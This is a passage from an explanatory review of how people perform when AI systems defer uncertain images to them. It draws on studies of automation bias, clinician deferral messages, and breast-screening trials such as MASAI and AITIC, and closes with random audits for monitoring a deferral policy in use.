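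Under the same weighting, people given no message would be right on about 60% of the full deferred set, barely more than the model, so deferral alone would improve accuracy only slightly.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when it is wrong. In the Serengeti study, it was strongest when people were unsure. It can also depend on experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without false marks, but only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both cases.

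### Clinicians who see only some of the predictions

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians several questions about each patient. Acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath, can result from pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient may have all three or none. Doctors usually treat pneumonia with antibiotics, heart failure with diuretics and COPD with steroids. A model used each patient's chest X-ray and data from their records to score each condition from 0 to 100.

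The 259 clinicians came from nine US states, and each worked through nine of 45 cases based on real patients. The first three cases had no AI. In the other six, 125 clinicians saw all the model's scores. The remaining 134 saw the words "the model defers to you" in place of any score likely to mislead them. They first had to confirm that this message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

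The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which of the model's 135 predictions to withhold. They picked 28, about nine in ten of which were wrong. The table covers only decisions about those 28 combinations of patient and condition.

| | Treatment accuracy | Unneeded treatments | Missed treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician without AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| With the mostly wrong predictions | 50% | 55% | 41% |
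| With a deferral message instead | 55% | 41% | 42% |

The second column shows the share of patients without a condition who were treated for it, and the third shows the share of patients with a condition who were not. Wrong predictions led to more errors of both kinds. When the wrong predictions were withheld, unneeded treatments fell back to the level without AI, but clinicians missed as many treatments as when they saw those predictions. For a patient with severe pneumonia, a missed antibiotic can be worse than an unnecessary one.

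The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not and may be due to chance. The paper compares each AI group with the cases without AI but reports no direct test of 50% against 55%, so there is some doubt about how much accuracy the deferral messages recovered.

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. Or the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily and so seemed more likely to be the cause. The study did not test either explanation.

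The design also limits what the comparison can show. Every clinician first did the cases without AI, so part of the change could come from tiredness or haste later in a 20-minute online survey. No real patient depended on the answers. A working system would have to choose which predictions to withhold without knowing the diagnoses, so it would hide more correct predictions and show more wrong ones.

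With deferral messages, the share of missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% among clinicians who had not used AI in their practice, but only from 35% to 37% among those who had. Experience with AI may have helped, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups reliably.

### Why the two results differ

The Serengeti participants answered one question per photograph. The notice gave them a reason to look harder, and when the prediction was absent, there was nothing else on the screen to follow. The clinicians answered three questions per patient and often saw the model's answers to one or two of them. People may interpret a blank beside two scores differently from a blank on its own. Jabbour and colleagues consider this the main difference.

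The measures differ too, because the Serengeti results give overall accuracy without separating missed animals from false alarms. A similar shift towards misses could therefore have accompanied the gain. The comparison groups also differed, since the clinicians did their first three cases before hearing of the model, while the Serengeti participants knew about theirs from the start.

A hospital could not use either result to correct its own simulations. A department that defers whole images might benefit from the notice, while one that withholds individual findings from a longer report has more reason to check for missed conditions.

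### A pile with an unusual mix of images

Deferral also changes which images a reviewer sees. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. About 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the systems deferred 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. Collapsed lungs were therefore four to five times as common among the deferred images as in the full collection, though still a minority.

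When the researchers deliberately skewed the training set, one class could make up about 90% of the images the model deferred. To find out how this imbalance affects people, they asked 226 members of the public to classify 150 deferred pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. The two classes were split either evenly or nine to one, and participants did not know the proportions. The researchers drew the pictures from the same collection each time. The approximate figures in the table are calculated from the published averages.

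| Share of the pile | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on other galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 86% |
| 50% | 72% | about 78% |
| 90% | 62% | about 65% |

People were least accurate on the class that made up most of the pile. This reverses a well-known effect in visual search, where people overlook rare targets such as weapons in luggage. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and grew suspicious when they kept giving the same answer. They support this by showing that when participants switched answers after a long run of the same one, they were more often wrong in the skewed piles. That is weak evidence, because when 90% of the galaxies are smooth, most switches away from "smooth" will be wrong whatever the reason for them.

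Radiologists moved in the other direction. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer. The radiologists did not know what proportion of the 758 women had cancer. They worked in pairs and discussed doubtful cases, as Swedish screening normally requires.

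| Reading the same mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| List with half cancers | 81% | 67% |
| Same list, with AI output | 75% | 86% |

When half the cases on the list were cancers, the readers found more of the cancers than the original screening had, but raised many more false alarms. Among 1,000 healthy women, a specificity of 98% means 20 false alarms and 67% means 330. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually noticed how common cancer was and became readier to report it. But different radiologists had done the original screening, with access to the women's biopsy history, and a false alarm in a study causes no woman any anxiety. Most sets of images that a model defers would also contain a smaller share of cancers than this list.

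The AI output in the last row moved the radiologists towards the model's balance between misses and false alarms. With it, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it. The automation bias also prevented many false alarms, so whether it did more harm than good depends on how a screening programme weighs missed cancers against false alarms.

The mammogram study gives reason to doubt both error rates in a simulation based on past readings. A reader's sensitivity and specificity in ordinary screening may not apply to a list in which the model has concentrated the suspicious cases.

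### Fatigue and lost practice

Large studies of ordinary screening don't show a simple decline in performance as reviewers read more images, though a reviewer who gets only difficult images might tire sooner. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the work of 360 experts on mammograms from more than a million women in England. Cancer detection stayed level as experts read mammograms from up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. Over the same stretch, the share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mainly because of fewer false alarms, and the average reading time fell from 74 to 55 seconds.

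These experts chose their own pace and breaks, and almost all their images were of healthy women, so the results may not apply to experts who must get through a fixed quota of hard cases. Other evidence also conflicts with the results. In the radiologist study that Mou and colleagues used to motivate their model of changing expert accuracy, false alarms became more common as the morning went on. In the galaxy experiment, accuracy did not change over 150 deferred images, but the session was short.

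Easy images may also help keep people interested. In 2015, the MICO Project's *Blank and non-blank images in Snapshot Serengeti* varied the share of empty photographs that volunteers saw on the website that supplied Bondi's images. Volunteers stayed longer when more of the photographs were empty, perhaps because an animal was then a rarer reward. A system that removes obvious blanks could therefore make volunteers leave sooner. The experiment did not measure their accuracy, and its result may not apply to paid radiologists, who can't leave when they get bored.

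However, *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) describes an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues which found that people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI system delegated cases to them, whether or not they knew about the delegation.

Loss of skill is a longer-term worry, and the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on live video. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study in which doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had used AI routinely. The study compared the periods before and after the software was introduced, so other changes could explain part of the drop.

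In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of using the software. The table gives the share of procedures in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
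| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant before-to-after change in either group. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest loss, and some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase.

In both colonoscopy studies, the doctors kept doing every procedure. With deferral, doctors would no longer see the easy images, so a new radiologist might see far fewer normal scans and have less chance to learn how much they vary. Doctors could plausibly lose skill this way, but these studies did not test that.

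### Human checks of police face-recognition results

Human checks on police face recognition have failed in documented cases. The program compares a picture of a suspect with a database and returns a list of similar faces. An examiner chooses a candidate or rejects them all, and detectives should then look for independent evidence. The system's safety depends on this human review, although the process is not strictly deferral, because the program never makes the final identification.

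In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft of watches he had not committed. Kashmir Hill reported the case that year in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*, in *The New York Times*. A facial recognition search using a still from the shop's camera had led to an old driving-licence photograph of Williams. The document reporting the match warned prominently that it was only a lead and not grounds for arrest. Police then showed the photograph in a line-up to a security contractor who had watched the footage but had not seen the theft in person. The contractor picked Williams, who spent about 30 hours in custody.

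The line-up was not an independent second opinion. The program searches for faces that resemble the picture, so an innocent person on its list is likely to look like the suspect to a human too. The Serengeti participants had the same problem of shared errors.

By January 2025, *The Washington Post* had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face-recognition matches. Its investigation *Arrested by AI* also found that 15 police departments had arrested people with no evidence connecting them to the crime except a match. We can't calculate an error rate from these known cases because there is no public count of all searches and their outcomes.

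Controlled tests give a better idea of how hard the task is. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) studied a system that screens passport applications for fraud. People who checked its candidate lists made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate.

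In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit's police agreed not to arrest anyone solely on the basis of a face-recognition result or a line-up that directly follows one. They must also have evidence from outside the picture, and a reviewer needs the same kind of evidence when an image is difficult for both her and the model.

### Better messages, training and blind first readings

For a single question about a whole image, the Serengeti experiment supports telling the reviewer that the model deferred but not what it predicted. The result comes from one task with members of the public, and Bondi and colleagues do not expect the same pattern in every setting. They suggest testing messages that say how uncertain the model is. Another option is to show the reviewer a list of possible labels, since experiments indicate that a list can help people even when the model's top answer is wrong.

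When a system withholds only some of its findings, a clear message may not be enough. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had to show that they understood deferral, but they still missed more treatments. Pesenti and colleagues have proposed, but not tested, warning reviewers that the deferred images may be unevenly mixed and building systems that account for how the mix changes human accuracy.

Abstention can also change how people treat the answers a system does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied personal-finance decisions with an AI adviser that withheld its advice at random. People who considered themselves expert accepted more of the remaining advice than they did from an adviser that always answered, while other people tended to accept less. If radiologists behave similarly, a model that abstains on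 some images could make consultants more likely to accept its other answers and trainees less likely to.

The evidence that training helps is mixed. Sánchez's review includes a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy. The passport study suggests that specialist training in the visual task helps more than practice with the software, although its examiners also had more experience. Jabbour and colleagues propose formal training in what a deferral means, followed by tests in a working clinic.

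In a blind first reading, the reviewer gives her own label before she sees the model's. This protects her first answer from automation bias, but she may then ignore good advice. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, tested this order with more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings. The professionals' average accuracy rose by two percentage points once they saw the AI advice, and they neglected useful advice more often than they followed bad advice.

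A system can also show its answer selectively, after a person has made a first reading. Giacchetta and colleagues describe an experiment by Noti and Chen in which people predicted the behaviour of defendants before trial. Noti and Chen's program showed a risk score only when it predicted that the score would be more accurate than the person's first estimate. This improved people's predictions compared with always showing the score.

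Showing reviewers the model's answer after a blind reading may add little for deferred images, because the model has already flagged that answer as doubtful. In the Serengeti study, the answer would have had to be right about 60% of the time for showing it to help. A hospital could therefore start with blind readings alone, then test on a random sample of deferred images whether revealing the model's answer afterwards corrects more errors than it causes. It should also let reviewers reply that they cannot tell. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people used that reply less often when they had AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate.

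## Trials of AI triage and deferral in breast screening

No patient's health depended on the answers in the experiments with reviewers. The largest tests with real patients come from breast screening.

A screening exam usually consists of four X-ray images, two of each breast. In most European programmes, two readers, usually radiologists, assess every exam, which is called double reading. If an exam looks suspicious, the woman gets a recall, an invitation to return for further tests. When the two readers disagree, many programmes use arbitration, in which one or more further readers make the decision. Some English centres arbitrate every recall, even when both readers agree. In Córdoba, Spain, there is no arbitration and either reader can recall a woman, according to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*.

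An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that is diagnosed before the next screening round. Some grow quickly and were invisible at the time of screening, but ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives an estimate that readers could have spotted 20% to 30% of interval cancers on the previous mammogram. A programme may take two or three years to learn about a missed cancer, whereas further tests reveal a false alarm within weeks.

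Breast screening suits large tests of AI because programmes read huge numbers of exams, and double reading lets them drop one human reading and still have another. Many countries are also short of readers. The UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, according to Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. The German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covered 463,094 women. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, radiologists in that study found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. But the study did not assign women at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

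### Routing by risk and routing by uncertainty

A system can divide exams by how likely cancer is or by how unsure the model is. The largest trials use the first method, often called triage. The table applies simple versions of both to three invented exams.

| Exam | Model's probability of cancer | Entropy | Routing by risk | Routing by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.10 | One reader or none | AI clears the woman |
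| B | 40% | 0.67 | Two readers | Two readers |
| C | 97% | 0.13 | Two readers | AI recalls the woman |

Exam C has a high risk score and a low doubt score, so triage gives it the most human attention and deferral gives it none. The two methods treat exam A the same way, and nearly all exams in a screening programme are of healthy women. Evidence from triage therefore bears on whether AI alone can safely clear a woman, but it doesn't show whether a doubt score picks out the exams that need a human.

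### Verboom's simulation of hybrid reading

Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands simulated uncertainty-based deferral on 41,469 past exams from 15,522 women in Utrecht. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the society that published the study, describes the rule:

1. The AI gives each exam a probability of malignancy and an uncertainty score.
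2. If the uncertainty is above one threshold, two radiologists read the exam as usual.
3. Otherwise the AI decides alone. It recalls the woman if the probability of malignancy is above a second threshold and clears her if it is not.

The researchers tested eight uncertainty measures (HealthDay, *AI mammography interpretation model with uncertainty quantifications can reduce radiologist workload*, 2025) and chose the entropy of the average probability of malignancy in the most suspicious region of the images. They set the thresholds using data from half of the women and tested the rule on the other half.

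| | Double reading | Hybrid reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 exams | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Recalls per 1,000 exams | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Radiologists' readings | 100% | 61.9% |

The AI's predictions were certain for 38% of the exams, which accounts for the whole reduction in workload. These exams contained 9.8 cancers per 1,000, against 8.6 per 1,000 among the uncertain exams, so they were not the low-risk ones, though the difference could be due to chance. The AI separated cancers from healthy exams much better when its predictions were certain, with an AUROC of 0.96 compared with 0.87. Its sensitivity on the certain exams was 85.4%, a little below the 88.9% of double reading.

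The rule would have missed a 52-year-old woman's cancer. The first radiologist had cleared her but the second had not, and arbitration led to a recall and a diagnosis of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer. The AI gave her exam a low probability of malignancy and a low uncertainty score, so hybrid reading would have cleared her without a radiologist seeing the images.

Radiologists also made more mistakes on the exams with uncertain AI scores, as Verboom explained in Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. Cino and colleagues found the same overlap between networks and dermatologists, and in many deferral systems it would cancel much of the benefit. It matters less here because the uncertain exams get the same double reading as before, so all the added risk lies in the 38% of exams that no radiologist reads. The overlap does limit how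 much hybrid reading could improve on current practice, since the exams left to radiologists include the ones they also find hardest.

Cancers were about as common in the deferred exams as in the others, so the radiologists would not face the unusual mix of classes that changed people's answers in the galaxy experiment. But they would see a higher proportion of difficult images. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain score, and dense tissue can hide a tumour from both people and programs.

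The saving depends on the screening programme. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the numbers would probably not carry over to countries such as the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each exam, although the method might. The exams date from 2003 to 2018, which is another reason for caution.

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) had earlier tested a system that decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to radiologists. That study, Verboom's simulation and the CoDoC study all reused past readings.

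### MASAI, a randomised trial of one reader or two

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The analysis covers 105,915 of them. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara scored each exam's risk from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of exams at each score. One radiologist read exams scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

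The AI also helped with the reading itself. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could switch on marks that highlighted suspicious areas, but were told to do so only after finishing their own reading. For the 1% of exams with the highest risk, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In both groups, they could send a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

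Hernström and colleagues reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the interval cancers a year later in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Radiologists' readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
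| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44.2%. The trial's main purpose was to check that this did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so the AI policy passed this test of noninferiority. AJMC (2026) reported the result as a 12% reduction, which is the best single estimate, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

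The rise in sensitivity is better established, although it needs some interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other:

338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%

262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Without that reduction, it would have had 93 interval cancers and its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so most of the improvement in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Many of these would probably have been found at the next screening round, and finding them earlier may make treatment easier. Others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues offer some reassurance about this, reporting that most of the extra invasive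 cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and that there was no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless.

MASAI tested whether one radiologist with AI support can replace two without it for nine in ten exams. At least one radiologist read every exam, including those with a risk score of 1. The AI never cleared or recalled a woman by itself, so in deferral terms its coverage was zero, and the trial did not measure abstention or deferral.

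MASAI also tested the triage and the reading support together. Removing a second reader cannot by itself reveal cancers that two readers would have missed, so the extra detections must have come from something else, most likely the scores and marks. The trial had no group of women whose exams were all double-read with AI support, so it could not show whether single reading missed cancers that a second reader would have found.

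Some features of the trial limit how far the result applies. All the mammograms came from one manufacturer's machines and were read by 16 radiologists, most with more than five years of screening experience. The software also failed to analyse 342 exams in the AI group. Those exams had standard double reading instead, which would not be possible in a programme with no second readers.

Sánchez describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women in MASAI, done before the interval-cancer results were available. Screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it. The difference was not quite statistically significant, but it was enough to show that detection had not dropped.

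### AITIC and the exams that AI would clear alone

The AITIC trial in Córdoba went further by testing a strategy in which no radiologist reads the low-risk exams. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. The trial used the same version of Transpara as MASAI but a different rule. Syfrah's *NCT04949776* (2021), a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes that rule.

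| Risk score | Readers in MASAI's AI group | Readers in AITIC's AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | None |
| 8 to 9 | One, with AI marks | Two, with AI support |
| 10 | Two, with AI marks | Two, with AI support |

Standard practice requires 200 readings per 100 exams. If each score covered exactly a tenth of exams, MASAI's rule would require 110 readings and AITIC's 60. The actual figures were about 115 for MASAI and 73 for AITIC.

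The design was paired, so both strategies covered the exams of the same 31,301 women. The main results are in Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in radiologists' workload | – | 63.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The increase in detection was statistically significant, but the recall rate rose by about the same proportion, 15%. Among 31,301 women, the increase of 0.7 percentage points meant about 220 more recalls, with about 30 more cancers detected. The ratio of roughly seven extra recalls to each extra cancer is close to the ratio under standard reading.

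Nearly all of the change in detection and recall came from ordinary two-dimensional mammograms, where cancer detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast from several X-rays, neither changed significantly, but the workload still fell by 65.5%. A programme that uses tomosynthesis might therefore reduce its workload without increasing recalls or detecting more cancers.

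As in MASAI, leaving exams unread could not have raised detection, so the gain must come from the riskiest third of exams, which two radiologists read with AI support. The increase from 6.3 to 7.3 is net of any cancers missed among the unread exams. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, includes a study by Dahlblom in which an AI gatekeeper screened out some exams and two human readers read the rest. Detection fell from 8.60 to 8.19 per 1,000 and recalls fell from 3.60% to 2.81%, so triage may lower detection.

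The registry entry does not specify which strategy determined whether a woman was recalled, but it does specify that two radiologists would read every exam without AI as part of the standard strategy, so the low-risk exams had human readings too. The programme's usual rule is to recall a woman if either reader asks for it. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from ScreenPoint Medical, the company that makes Transpara, counts 11 cancers that the AI strategy missed and 54 that standard reading missed. Doctors would normally learn of both groups only if women flagged by either strategy were recalled for further tests. If so, no woman in the trial went without follow-up because of a low AI score.

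Those counts differ by 43, while the detection rates imply only about 30 extra cancers, and the company's summary does not explain the gap. It also reports that, for 91% of the cancers the AI strategy missed, only one of the two radiologists in standard reading had noticed the cancer, which suggests that these cancers were subtle. But subtle cancers can still be dangerous, and screening uses a second reader to catch what one reader overlooks.

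Regulators have approved Transpara as an aid to a physician, not as the only reader. Elías-Cabot and colleagues accept that a programme would need more than their results before it left exams without a human reader. According to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, they want automatic image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the AI's performance in place first.

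### AI as the second reader in the NHS

A programme can also keep one human reading of every exam and replace the other with AI. Disagreements between the human and the AI go to arbitration, so the result depends on how the arbitrators respond to the AI's opinion. Warren and colleagues had people carry out the arbitration, which earlier studies had mostly simulated.

One study compared two ways of reading past exams from 50,000 women at two London screening centres. The first used the opinions of the two original readers, and the second combined the first reader's opinion with the output of a Google system. Whenever the local rules called for arbitration, a pair of readers examined the images and made a new decision. 22 readers made 8,732 of these decisions. In the AI arm, they saw the first reader's notes and the boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas. The study excluded 8.7% of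 the women because the AI could not process their exams, for example because of breast implants.

| After arbitration | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Arbitrations | 3,449 | 5,283 |

Both figures for the AI arm were noninferior, with a margin of five percentage points. Sensitivity was much lower than in MASAI because Warren and colleagues followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers found at the next screening round as misses, which let them check whether AI could find cancers earlier.

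Before arbitration, when a recall from either reader was counted, the arm with AI flagged about a third of the cancers that readers had originally missed. The table shows how many of those flags remained after arbitration.

| Cancers | Two human readers, before | Two human readers, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
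| Found at next round | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer, 80 of whom had interval cancers or cancers found at the next round. A simulation that assumed arbitrators always recognise a correct flag would have predicted far earlier detection than the study found.

The arbitrators had reasons besides stubbornness to disagree with the AI. Experts had marked where the cancer was for 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of those cases the AI was right to recall the woman but had drawn its boxes somewhere else, which gave the arbitrators no good reason to agree. In another 20 it marked both the cancer and harmless areas. For about three quarters of the 93 women, the arbitrators also had earlier mammograms, which the AI does not use, and a shadow that has not changed in three years looks less alarming. They also had many false alarms to reject, and when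 the AI recalled a woman without cancer and the case went to arbitration, they correctly overruled it 74% of the time.

The extra arbitration offsets some of the reduction in work. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that arbitrates every recall. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 36% and 44% at the two centres, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. But applying that assumption to their published counts gives a reduction of about a third at each centre. This calculation excludes exams that the AI could not process, which would still need two human readers.

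The readers did not become confident in the AI. In a survey at the end, 15 of the 21 who replied chose "somewhat trusted", the second-lowest of five options. Warren and colleagues suggest, but did not test, showing the AI's confidence in each box and telling readers which flags turned out to be cancers.

### What each design can show

These studies differ in whether readers responded to the new system and whether the women's later health depended on it.

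| Design | Example | Readers respond to the new system | Later cancers show the effect of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with past readings | Verboom and colleagues | No | In part |
| Past exams with new arbitration | Warren and colleagues | At arbitration only | In part |
| Paired trial | AITIC | Yes | No |
| Randomised trial | MASAI | Yes | Yes |

A simulation is cheap and can compare many rules on the same exams. Verboom and colleagues used one to test eight uncertainty measures. But the results are limited by past readers' decisions about which women had further tests. If the AI would have recalled a woman whom both radiologists cleared, she had no biopsy, and any cancer she had counts only if it appeared later. Long follow-up, as in the NHS study, reduces this problem. A simulation also cannot show how radiologists would read a list made up only of uncertain exams.

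Thresholds set using past exams may also need adjusting in live use. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion to the NHS study, researchers ran the AI alongside normal care at 12 London sites. For the last four weeks, they switched to a threshold that produced fewer recalls.

A paired trial needs far fewer women than a randomised one to detect a difference in cancers found. It compares both strategies on the same women, which removes the differences between groups, so only the cancers that one strategy found and the other missed affect the comparison. If AITIC had split its women into two groups of about 15,650, the same detection rates would have given roughly 99 cancers in one group and 114 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

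A paired trial can't show what would happen if a programme used only one of the strategies. If a recall under either strategy leads to treatment, a cancer that only the AI strategy missed can be treated before it becomes an interval cancer, which protects the woman but hides the harm that the AI strategy would have done on its own.

Some prospective studies protect women by letting the AI add recalls but not prevent them. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an NHS study known as GEMINI, two human readers and, if necessary, a third reached a decision without seeing the AI's output. If they cleared a woman whom the AI would have recalled, senior readers reviewed her exam with the AI's marked areas visible. This is a safe way to measure how many extra cancers AI can find, but it gives no direct evidence about leaving exams unread by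 humans.

Only a randomised trial puts the policy into practice in one group and measures the consequences. Such a trial needs a great many women because interval cancers are rare. Even with more than 100,000 participants, MASAI could not rule out an 18% increase in interval cancers. It also tested the software, thresholds, marks and instructions together, so its result cannot show which of them produced the benefit.

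### A randomised trial of uncertainty-based deferral

None of these trials tested hybrid reading, in which a model decides alone on the mammograms it is certain about and passes the rest to radiologists. Verboom has called for a prospective trial of this approach. The most informative version would randomly assign women to standard double reading or hybrid reading and count interval cancers in both groups.

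MASAI and AITIC are a reason to add a third group, in which two radiologists read every exam with AI support. If the radiologists in the hybrid group also saw the AI's marks, they would probably find more cancers among the uncertain exams, and that gain could hide cancers missed among the exams they never saw. Comparing the hybrid group with the third group would show any such loss. The trial should also record how accurate the radiologists are on the uncertain exams, since Verboom's finding about their mistakes comes from ordinary work, where they did not know which exams were uncertain.

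Such a trial could begin more cautiously by having radiologists also check the recalls that the AI would make alone, as Verboom suggests. Most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, according to RSNA, and in the simulation the AI alone made 19% of the recall decisions. With about 24 recalls per 1,000 exams, radiologists would read only four or five more exams per 1,000, so almost all of the 38% reduction in reading would remain. The check would prevent some false alarms but would not help women whom the AI had wrongly cleared. To find out how often that happens before relying on the AI's decisions, a programme could first run hybrid reading as a paired trial, with two radiologists still reading every exam.

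## Checking a deferral policy after it is in use

Trials before deployment test a deferral policy with the patients, cameras and reviewers available at the time. All of these can change, so a hospital has to keep measuring the policy's results. Deferral makes this harder because no person reads the images that the model does not defer.

### Errors that nobody sees

Suppose a skin clinic's model classifies 50,000 photographs a year and defers another 10,000. If it labels a melanoma benign with high confidence, the clinic learns of the error only if the patient comes back, and she may go elsewhere. If 300 of the model's classifications are wrong and only 20 of these errors are discovered, the clinic's records show an error rate of 0.04%, although the true rate is 0.6%.

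Some common quality checks can also miss errors on images the model answers itself. Lundström and Lindvall (2022), in *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI*, describe logs of every case in which a clinician changes or rejects the AI's result. Under deferral, such a log contains nothing about the images the model answered, because no clinician reviewed them. Software can also monitor the model's outputs for shifts without any labels, but Lundström and Lindvall note that accuracy can fall while the distribution of outputs stays the same.

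A random audit fills the gap. The clinic picks 2% of the answered photographs by chance, and people label them without seeing the model's answers. Suppose they find six errors in 1,000 photographs:

estimated error rate = 6 ÷ 1,000 = 0.6%

estimated errors in the year = 0.006 × 50,000 = 300

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 1.3%, or roughly 110 to 650 wrong answers. The estimate is imprecise, but it covers all 50,000 photographs, including those the model got wrong with high confidence.

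The clinic can also sample some images more heavily than others for the audit, if it records the sampling rates and corrects for them. In this example, it uses half of the same 1,000 readings to check answers close to the deferral threshold.

| Answered photographs | Number | Audited | Errors found | Photographs each one represents | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the threshold | 5,000 | 500 | 15 | 10 | 150 |
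| All others | 45,000 | 500 | 2 | 90 | 180 |

The estimate is 330 errors, or 0.66%. Without the correction, 17 errors in 1,000 would give an estimate of 1.7%. The clinic learns more about the doubtful answers this way, but each error found among the confident ones now adds 90 to the estimated total, so that part of the estimate is less precise.

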